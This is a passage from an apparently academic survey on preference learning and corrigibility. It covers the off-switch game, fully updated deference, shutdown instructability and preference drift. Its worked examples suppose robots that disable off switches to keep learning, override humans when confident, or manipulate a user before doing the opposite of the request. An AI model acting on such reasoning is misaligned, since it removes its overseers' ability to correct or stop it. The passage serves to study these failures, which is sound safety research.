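The last row contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the other rows can't make up for it, and the total is −1.05. Better information about θ makes the faulty robot favor the risky action more strongly, because it values that action at 28 when it is unsure of θ and at 54 when it knows that θ is 1.

Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0, available after the robot chooses the risky action but before the loss occurs. If the robot decides whether to obey, nothing changes, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from continuing. If its programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A correct robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

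The hard-coded response also fails to prevent the loss if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown command doesn't work, because the robot takes that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down removes its incentive to do this, but then a correct robot also shuts down and the game has zero value.

Carey chose the numbers to make the point, and the game provides little evidence of how common such errors are. Without the shutdown option, the game has a positive value if the probability of a sign error is below about 6%. But the game shows why the guarantees of earlier theorems about cooperative robots do not hold here, since those theorems assume that the robot's belief and reward formula are correct. They include the theorems for the off-switch game, in which an uncertain robot lets a human switch it off.

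### Obeying or inferring

One of those theorems concerns whether a robot should follow orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human who orders an action at every step and a robot that may carry out a different one. An action's reward is the sum of its features, weighted by θ. An obedient robot always follows the order. An inferring robot treats each order as evidence about θ and takes the action with the highest average reward under its belief about θ.

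With a correct model, the inferring robot does at least as well on average in every round as a robot that always obeys. It can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. The two robots do equally well only if the human never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot's eventual advantage was larger when the human was less rational, but it took longer to appear because the orders were less informative. The inferring robot also became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

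The result changes when the robot has the wrong features. When the robot that inferred preferences had extra features that the human didn't care about, it still beat the robot that followed orders and eventually reached the greatest possible advantage. It was also more obedient than a robot with exactly the right features. When it lacked features that the human did care about, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the robot that followed orders.

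Suppose a robot evaluates actions on two features, and its three possible actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action the only best one, so if the human orders it, the robot treats the order as a mistake. But the human may have chosen that action because it is the quietest. A robot that also had noise as a feature could explain the order and follow it. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

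They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, such as ten orders. For each order, it finds the θ that best fits that order alone and checks whether it would choose the ordered action under that θ. (It has to limit the size of θ, because otherwise a larger θ can always fit a single order better.) The robot will agree with an order if some θ makes the ordered action the best one, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model can't represent what the human wants. In that case, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its inferences. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

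For a robot that will later act alone, the test should happen during the learning phase. After a failed test, the robot should keep obeying orders, but nobody gives orders during deployment, so the sensible response to a failure is not to deploy the robot.

Carey objects that the test uses the same model it is meant to check. For example, a human might repeatedly choose a good action a⁺ over a bad action a⁻, while the robot's software records either action as a. The robot sees the human choose a every time and predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test. Afterwards it also chooses a, but its software always carries this out as a⁻. If a⁺ were the command to shut down, the robot would pass the test and then permanently ignore that command.

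### Objectives that leave things out

A missing feature also becomes more harmful as the robot gets better at pursuing the features in its objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which the human values every attribute but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

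The main example is a system that recommends content. The human values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. If these two start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, the total is 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are 7.1 and the others are zero.

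If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could take a little more from an omitted attribute and use it to increase one that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove a stronger result: the human's utility eventually falls below any level you care to name, whichever attributes the objective includes. This requires:

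- that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than any given level of utility
- that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough
- that the robot keeps optimising until its objective is as high as possible, or grows without limit

The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and each further increase brings less benefit per unit of resources. If the first condition fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. In the recommendation example, the second condition limits the damage, because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

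Learning better weights for revenue and engagement wouldn't help, because the system would still give diversity and well-being no value. One solution is to keep all the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain, but it's hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human could regularly replace the objective with one that covers whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can keep improving the outcome if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the human can react. A robot in a deployment phase with no human input can't use this solution, but it could instead limit how far it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss this approach.

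Adding something to the objective that doesn't belong can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a robot that should reach a goal worth a large reward M, but whose learned reward function also gives M/20 to a state that is useful only for getting there. After reaching the goal, the robot has to spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more learned reward on average by staying in the intermediate state forever and never reaching the goal. A robot could make this error if it saw a person often visit the supply cupboard and inferred that they like being there.

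### What a check before deployment can detect

Developers can detect an error if it makes the robot's predictions differ from what people do. The office robot whose prior stopped at ½ would predict that the human picks each of the three options a third of the time. A human with θ = 0.6, β = 1 and no walk makes two paperclips 40% of the time and two staples 27% of the time. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would need about 365 observed choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so ten would almost certainly be too few.

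When the human has to fetch the wire, more choices in the same room would never reveal the robot's error, because the robot already predicts those choices exactly. Developers would have to change the situation. If they moved the wire next to the human, new choices would indicate θ = 0.6 instead of 0.4, and no fixed θ could explain both sets of choices. Developers could also show the human the planned batch of 90 staples. The human would probably object, since they don't have to fetch the wire when the robot makes paperclips.

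Developers can also repeat the analysis with different assumptions and see whether the robot's policy changes, which Jewson describes as a sensitivity analysis. In the example with θ = 0.3, changing β from 1 to 5 would switch the robot from staples to the mixed batch, so the developers would know they had to measure β. The method covers only the alternatives that somebody thinks to try, and nobody would have tried adding a penalty for the walk without first noticing where the wire was.

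Watching the robot act in a simulation can reveal errors that don't show up in its own calculations. In Carey's game, a faulty robot would take the risky action after the human had recommended the safe one, and a few trials with θ = 1 would reveal this. The robot that confuses a⁺ with a⁻ is harder to detect because its records would look perfect, so the observer would have to watch its actions directly.

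Even a realistic trial can end too early. Early in the recommendation example, revenue, engagement and the human's total all increase together. Developers who stopped the trial when all four attributes reached 5 would have measured only improvement, and the decline would have begun after release. Carey argues that a robot therefore needs a shutdown mechanism that is small and simple enough to verify separately and that works even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong.

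## Whether the robot still accepts correction after learning

Carey's shutdown mechanism works whether or not the robot agrees with the person who uses it. Researchers have also tried to design a robot that has its own incentive to accept correction. If the robot knows that its estimate of θ may be wrong and that the human knows θ, an order to stop gives it useful evidence about θ, and it has no incentive to resist. But the learning phase is supposed to make the robot more certain of θ, which weakens its incentive to accept correction.

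### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can:

- act at once without giving the human a say, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

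A rational human allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Without the human, the robot's best choice is worth either E[U] or 0, whichever is higher. The gain from deferring is therefore

gain = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This gain is the value of information again, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

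Suppose the robot believes that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the action three quarters of the time, and the actions they allow are worth 1.5 on average, so deferring is worth 9/8, which is 1/8 more than acting at once.

Now suppose the robot learns more and concludes that U lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Acting at once is still worth 1. A rational human would allow the action in every case, so deferring is also worth 1. If the human wrongly blocks 5% of good actions, deferring is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better by acting at once. Before it learned more, it would have deferred to the same human, because deferring was worth about 1.07 (95% of 9/8) and acting at once was worth 1.

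Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the robot is certain of U, deferring to the human is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational.

### How many mistakes the robot tolerates

A short calculation shows how the robot's tolerance for human error depends on its belief. Let G be E[max(U, 0)], the average contribution of the cases where the action is good, and B be E[max(−U, 0)], the average loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − B. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εB. A robot that would otherwise act should therefore defer only if

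ε < B / (G + B)

As the robot becomes surer that the action is good, B shrinks towards zero, and so does the error rate it will tolerate.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an assistant called Rob who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The table compares two versions of Rob's belief with the two beliefs above, each spread evenly over a range.

| Range of U | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Highest tolerable error rate |
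|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 (hotel) | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −1 to 3 | 1 | 1.125 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 (hotel) | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and stops deferring if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Such an error rate is easy to reach, since Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will not defer.

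Neth also questions the result that robots will always value information, which assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. A robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating is also too slow in many problems, so a realistic robot should allow for errors in its own reasoning.

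The simple error rate ε treats every mistake as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational human, who mostly errs when little is at stake. The probability that this human allows the action is

p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where a higher β again means a more rational human. (Their paper defines β the other way round.) If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

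σ² · E[p′(U)] − |μ| · P(override)

The slope p′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U. An override goes against the robot's best guess, and the second term is the expected loss if overrides happened at random. With μ = 1 and β = 1, deferring gains 0.21 when σ is 2 and nothing when σ is about 1.4. When σ is zero, deferring loses 0.27, because the human blocks an action worth 1 about 27% of the time.

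A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the formula that justifies not deferring in this case also does so for a robot that is confident but wrong, and the robot can't tell whether it is wrong.

Designers could try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. In simulations with a population of customers, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

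### A robot that keeps only its best estimate

The mean rule holds only if the robot receives no new evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch breaks this condition, because the human's decision to press it is evidence about θ.

If the robot uses the mean anyway, it treats the human's decision as unrelated to U. If it assigns probability p to the human allowing the action, it values deferring at p · E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. It therefore calculates no gain from asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

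For example, suppose the office robot believes that θ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and plans to make 90 staples, but the human can veto this and get the mixed batch instead. Compared with the mixed batch, the staples are worth between −5 and 13, and 4 on average. A robot that uses its whole belief would value deferring to a rational human at about 4.7. A robot that keeps only the mean, θ = 0.4, would value the staples at exactly 4 and expect no benefit from deferring.

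Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show the same effect with real learning algorithms. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these choices and decides whether to try a new recipe, leave things as they are, or let the human decide.

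Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, and compared four ways of learning from the same message. A robot that kept only the most probable estimate never deferred. The other three methods kept some measure of uncertainty, and with each of them the robot sometimes deferred. The differences between these three were small, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none. The researchers conclude that developers should avoid models without one, such as an ordinary neural network that outputs a single estimate.

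The developers of a robot that will act alone have to decide what to install. If they install only the best policy for the mean reward, the robot has no uncertainty left that could make it defer, so any ability to stop it must come from a separate mechanism.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Even a robot that keeps its whole belief may not defer for long. In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. AI safety researchers have developed this possibility into an objection that they call the problem of fully updated deference. The argument has seven steps:

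1. The robot is unsure which of several reward functions is the right one, and no single outcome is close to the best for all of them.
2. It believes that people's behaviour depends on the right one. A person reaching for the off switch is therefore evidence that the robot's plan is bad.
3. If this were the only evidence it could get, the robot would do better to shut down and leave the task to people than to continue with a plan that is probably wrong.
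4. However, if people's behaviour is evidence, the robot can also learn by watching them. With enough time, it can learn as much about the right reward function as the evidence allows.
5. A very capable robot expects to use this knowledge better than people would on their own. It would therefore rather stay on, learn and act than be off.
6. Once it has used all the evidence, it can do nothing about the uncertainty that remains except average over it. It then acts as if it had a single fixed reward function, and has no further reason to defer.
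7. A robot that can foresee all this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

Step 6 follows from the theorem about the mean. Step 7 is the most surprising, because it means that uncertainty might not produce deference even at the start. For the robot that believes U is between −1 and 3, deferring to a human who wrongly blocks 5% of good actions is worth about 1.07. If the robot could instead disable the switch, learn U exactly by watching the human, and then choose, it would get 1.125 minus the utility lost by watching. It would disable the switch if that loss were less than about 0.06, even though it is as uncertain as in the original game. Future tasks would strengthen the incentive to disable the switch, because a robot that is off can't help with any of them.

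The first step also matters. In the office, a robot that knows nothing about θ can still make the mixed batch, which is worth 50. A human who switched it off would have to make items alone, and in the original game they can make only two, worth at most 2. The robot would therefore have no reason to accept a complete shutdown, however uncertain it was, although the human could still improve on its choice of batch.

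Making the reward function impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. If the robot believed that people's behaviour revealed nothing about the reward function, it would also learn nothing from seeing someone reach for the off switch. People could fix a bad prior by replacing it, but the robot would have a reason to resist that too, because it would expect a robot with a different prior to pursue the wrong thing, judged by its present prior.

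### When disobedience would be harmless

One reply is that the argument is correct but its conclusion isn't a problem. On this view, a robot that has correctly learned what is good for a person doesn't need to obey every order, just as good parents don't do everything an angry toddler demands. It is also fine for the robot to end up with a fixed reward function, as long as the function is right.

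The reply adds that the robot would have good reason to learn people's preferences correctly. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand years to learn one more fact about those preferences would take a millionth of its time. This would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

This reply assumes that the robot's prior gives the true reward function a probability above zero and that the robot's model of how people behave is accurate. Under those assumptions, it agrees with the result by Milli and colleagues that an inferring robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay that tests the assumptions of the off-switch game, likewise argues that the trouble with a fully updated robot comes from a wrong model or a wrong prior, and that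 human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people are irrational.

The reply is therefore correct only for a robot that nobody yet knows how to build. The office robot that ignored the walk to the wire became almost certain of the wrong θ. If the human objected to its staples, it would have the same grounds for overruling the human as a robot that was right about θ. Neth makes a similar point about Rob. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify the right reward function. But if human signals can mislead, the robot's deference depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

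People disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model would do. An optimist can point out that the evidence on the most important questions is overwhelming. For example, people say and show in countless ways that they don't want to be killed, so a robot would need a very poor model to miss it. A pessimist can answer that a robot that infers preferences only from actions has to rely on an assumption such as noisy rationality, even for choices where it fits badly. Skalse and Abate show that small errors in such a model can cause large errors in the reward, at least in the worst case. An off switch that the robot can't overrule protects against this possibility, but it allows some mistaken shutdowns if the robot was right.

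### What the human doesn't know

A robot may also decline to defer when nobody has made a mistake. The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

In one of their examples, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Another program writes the code, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

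| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. They block it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average result is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which the human allows on version 2.0. The average result is then 7/4. Legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, where the human would have preferred to block it, but the loss is only 1.

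Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and that it never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information that the assistant lacks. A learning phase moves a robot towards the second situation. Before learning, only the human knows θ. If the robot learns θ completely and can also see everything the human sees, the human no longer has any relevant information that the robot lacks.

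Between these extremes, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each make the assistant defer less often. Informing the human or allowing communication never reduces the best achievable average result, but developers can't assume that a better-informed human will be able to stop the robot more often.

### Many tasks and costly questions

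The games so far end after one decision, but a deployed robot usually has more work to do. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, and 99 rounds remain to try it. So the robot stays on and proposes the second action in the next round.

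The essay's simple fix is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects one action without ending the game. If the human still chooses shutdown, the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer, so it has no reason to stay on.

But this works only if the human chooses correctly, and people make more mistakes when judging long, complicated plans. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. Small steps can also be hard to judge. In the comments, a reader gives the example of asking people to approve each bit that an AI system sends over the internet, when they would have little idea of the consequences.

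The penalty for asking questions also limits deference, just as it ends the learning phase under the economic stopping rule. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending a message carries any penalty, however small, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Such a robot gains nothing from deferring, so any penalty makes deferring a net loss.

Acting without asking is less serious than resisting shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues interpret every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* separates the two, since a robot may skip a question and still stop when someone tells it to. In the essay's games, the robots that disobeyed usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. Such behaviour might be enough to avoid the worst outcomes, but it depends on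 the robot treating the rejection as good evidence about the plan.

### An objection to an outdated estimate

A very confident robot may act despite a correction. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and thinks that her answer is misleading 2% of the time. If she says no, the probability that she wants the hotel falls to about 16%. But the booking is worth 45 on average if she wants it and only −5 if she doesn't, so its average value is still about 2.8, and Rob makes it. As Neth explains, Rob gains nothing from hearing Alice's answer, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. He would rather not ask if he had to obey her answer.

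The effect is much stronger if the human's preferences have changed and the robot assumes that they can't. Suppose the office robot initially gives θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.6 a probability of 0.5 each. In the learning phase, the human is asked twelve times whether they prefer staples, and says yes every time. The robot assumes that each answer is right with probability 0.95, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 0.2 by 19, and the robot becomes almost certain of that value.

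A year later, θ has changed to 0.6, and the human objects every time the robot is about to make 90 staples. Suppose the robot can hear these objections and assumes they have the same error rate as the earlier answers. Each objection then divides the odds that θ is 0.2 rather than 0.6 by 19. After the first, the robot is still almost certain that θ is 0.2, so it concludes that the human has made a mistake. After the twelfth, the odds are even, but staples are still the best batch, worth 54 on average, so the robot makes them again. It switches to paperclips after the thirteenth objection.

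By then, it has made twelve batches worth 36 each that could have been worth 54, a total loss of 216. Anyone watching would have concluded much earlier that the human had changed their mind. The robot can't reach that conclusion, because its model gives a change in θ a probability of zero. It has to assume instead that the human made twelve mistakes in a row, either during the learning phase or since. If it had started the deployment phase completely certain that θ was 0.2, no number of objections would have been enough. (Allowing θ to change over time would let a recent objection count for more than an old answer.)

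So a longer learning phase, which normally improves the robot's estimate, also makes an outdated estimate harder to correct. With a hundred consistent answers instead of twelve, the human would need to object 101 times.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse in a robot that seems to behave well. A robot is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever this would be better for the human, given what the human has observed. It may do so without waiting for an order, which is useful in a deployment phase where nobody is supervising it. A robot is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

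- it is obedient, so it always shuts down on request
- it ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them
- it is cautious, so shutting it down does no harm on average

The third condition prevents the robot from making itself indispensable, for example by arranging things so that switching it off would be a disaster.

Carey and Everitt prove that a robot playing an assistance game is shutdown aligned if it knows the human's values and what the human has observed, it can control whether it shuts down, and the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. These conditions are demanding, and a robot with an outdated estimate of the human's values fails the first condition while believing that it knows those values.

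They also prove that, under certain conditions, a shutdown-aligned robot has to let the human give informed instructions and has to follow them. One condition is that, when the human requests shutdown or is not vigilant, the robot can't rule out that shutdown is better. A robot that is certain of θ may be able to rule this out, in which case the proof no longer shows that it has to obey.

The difference matters when the human changes their mind. Carey and Everitt call a robot non-obstructive if, after such a change, its policy is still at least as good for the human as shutting down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together guarantee this for every change that leaves the human vigilant, and that no weaker condition does. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee it. In their example, a chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but it also manipulates its user into making the wrong request,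 works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what they asked. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy is worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting down.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose that the robot maximise reward only among policies that are shutdown instructable. Developers can define obedience without knowing θ, although they still have to say what shutdown means for a robot that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other systems. Vigilance and caution are harder to define because they depend on what is actually good for the human. A robot that judged them by an outdated θ could conclude that the human was vigilant when the human had missed a problem, but it would still have to stop when the human told it to.

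## How an estimate of preferences becomes outdated

After seeing the human in the office make two staples, the robot estimated a mean θ of 1/6 and began making 90 staples a month. If θ has since changed to 0.8, each batch is worth 18, while 90 paperclips would be worth 72. The robot therefore produces 54 less value a month than it could, or 648 less over a year, while still calculating that each batch is worth 75.

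A smaller change may do no harm at all:

| θ now | Value of 90 staples | Best batch | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 75 | 90 staples, worth 75 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 90 staples, worth 54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 90 paperclips, worth 54 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 90 paperclips, worth 72 | 54 |

The estimate is already outdated at θ = 0.4, but the robot's regret stays at zero until θ passes 4/9. Regret then rises by 0.9 for every 0.01 increase in θ, and twice as fast once θ passes 5/9.

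### Why an estimate stops fitting

An estimate of a person's preferences may become outdated for at least four reasons. The person may change, or may still have been discovering what they like when the robot learned from them. New circumstances may bring out preferences that the robot never observed. The robot's own actions may also change the person. All four can look like noise, meaning variation in a person's answers while θ stays the same.

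If the person's preferences change permanently, answers given a year apart will disagree more often than answers given a day apart. Noise produces the same amount of disagreement however far apart the answers are.

A person who is still discovering what they like can mislead the robot even though θ is fixed. Someone who has hardly used paperclips might make staples out of habit, and the robot would learn the habit. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a person requests one of several options in each round, the robot decides which one they get, and only the person sees how good it was. If the robot always provides the option requested most often so far, its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts, provided the person knows the best option and only occasionally requests another. But the same robot can fail forever if the person is still learning and always requests whatever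 has worked best so far. After a few unlucky results with a better but unfamiliar option, the person stops requesting it, the robot keeps providing the familiar one, and neither tries the better option again.

As a person learns, their behaviour changes in response to their experiences, whereas noise does not depend on those experiences. Giles and Chan give the example of a person choosing between two actions, one that usually produces an apple and one that usually produces a banana. If the fruits are swapped half the time, the choice of action makes no difference, so a robot can't infer which fruit an experienced person likes from their choices. A person who is still learning doesn't know this yet, so they become more likely to repeat an action after it produces the fruit they like and less likely to repeat it after it doesn't. A robot can infer their preference from this change in behaviour,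 but not if it dismisses the change as noise.

New circumstances can also make the robot's estimate useless without changing θ, as with the robot that had never seen lava. A similar problem arises in medicine, because people often state their wishes about treatment before they are seriously ill. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, describe a projection bias, in which people assume that their present preferences will stay the same when their health and emotions change. In one study they reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Such a preference may switch back if the earlier circumstances return. In principle, a θ with a weight for every circumstance would never have to change, but the robot can learn only the weights that its evidence bears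 on.

The robot's influence is the hardest cause to detect from inside the deployment. A year of staples might lead the office to buy more staplers, so that θ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The value of the robot's batches would then rise from 54 to 72, but its regret would be zero before and after, so repeating the regret test would not reveal a problem. To learn whether the robot caused the change, developers would need to compare the person with similar people who had no robot, or a robot with a different policy. That comparison would not settle whether the new preference should count.

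Influence can also be deliberate and helpful. In one simulation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the robot first gave the person options to try, then let them choose for a while, and finally settled on the option it judged best. A robot that treated the person as an expert who made random errors skipped the first stage.

### How long a deployment test stays valid

When the reward is linear in θ, there is a limit to what a change in θ can do to a robot that has passed a regret test. Treat θ as a list of weights, and let Φ(π) be the feature totals that a policy π collects on average, so that the policy is worth θ·Φ(π). Let θ₀ be the weights at the time of the test and θ₁ the weights now. The robot follows π, and π₁ is the best policy for θ₁. The robot's regret is now

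θ₁·[Φ(π₁) − Φ(π)] = θ₀·[Φ(π₁) − Φ(π)] + (θ₁ − θ₀)·[Φ(π₁) − Φ(π)]

The first term on the right is how much better π₁ would have been than the robot's policy under the old weights. No policy could have beaten the robot's by more than its regret at that time, so

new regret ≤ old regret + ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ · ‖Φ(π₁) − Φ(π)‖

The regret grows by at most the size of the change in θ multiplied by the difference in features between the new best policy and the robot's policy. In the office example, if the best batch changes from 90 staples to 90 paperclips, this limit is 180 times the change in θ. If θ moves from 1/6 to 0.8, the limit is 114. The true regret is only 54, because the limit ignores the fact that the batch of paperclips was worth 60 less than the batch of staples under the old θ.

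The bound becomes an expiry date if developers know how fast θ can move. Let d be the most it can move in a month, D the largest difference in features between the robot's policy and any other, and ε the regret they will accept. The pass then holds for

(ε − old regret) / (d · D) months

For a robot whose belief is spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, the regret at the 95% level was zero. If θ moves by at most 0.01 a month, regret per batch grows by at most 1.8 a month. If developers accept a regret of 9 per batch, the robot's passing result therefore stays valid for 9/1.8 = 5 months. The 95% confidence still applies because the bound holds for every starting value of θ.

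Five months is very cautious. A robot with enough computing power can instead repeat the test with each sampled θ shifted by the largest possible drift. In the office, the robot's belief puts 95% probability on θ being below 0.317. Someone who starts at 0.317 and drifts steadily towards paperclips takes almost 23 months to reach the point where staples are worth 9 less than the mixed batch. Random drift is slower than steady drift. If θ is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.01 each month, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so it takes about 25 months to move 0.05, compared with 5 months for steady drift.

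But a sudden event can use up the whole allowance in a day. Like the test itself, the bound doesn't protect against new circumstances. It also requires a value for d, which a robot that assumes θ is fixed can't estimate, so developers have to rely on whatever is known about how people's answers change.

### Repeated choices about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured such changes over several days. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and years of life to be gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people wouldn't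 recognise the pairs. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a person departed from their most common choice. This happened 6–20% of the time on average. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

These figures alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed, because a noisily rational person with a fixed θ would also waver, especially between options of nearly equal value. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for agreement by chance. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, which constant noise would not produce, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

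They also tested how instability affects a system that predicts a person's choices. They split people at the median on two measures, consistency on the repeated pairs and agreement between session models. On both measures, 153 people were in the less stable half and 147 were in the more stable half. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, though this model made more errors than the individual networks for every group. Part of these differences would exist even if nobody's preferences had changed, because noisy answers are harder to predict.

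A better test of change is whether the error grows after training ends. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the first four sessions and used it to predict later ones. For the least stable group, the error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests. The rise narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) for the network trained on the second session. In an additional analysis, the error also rose by a small but significant amount for the most stable people after training on any of the first three sessions.

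Even when the error is growing, the cause can't be identified from the error alone. Many participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They could have worked out what they cared about, or they could have been tired of reading eight features per patient. A robot should adapt to the change in the first case but probably not in the second. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations, and that a study lasting days may miss larger changes that take longer. Their participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake.

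*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, followed far fewer people for slightly longer. Participants had up to ten sessions of similar comparisons over two weeks, and the analysis covered 19 people in a first experiment and 52 in a second. In the second, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs and 12–14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never departed from their usual choices.

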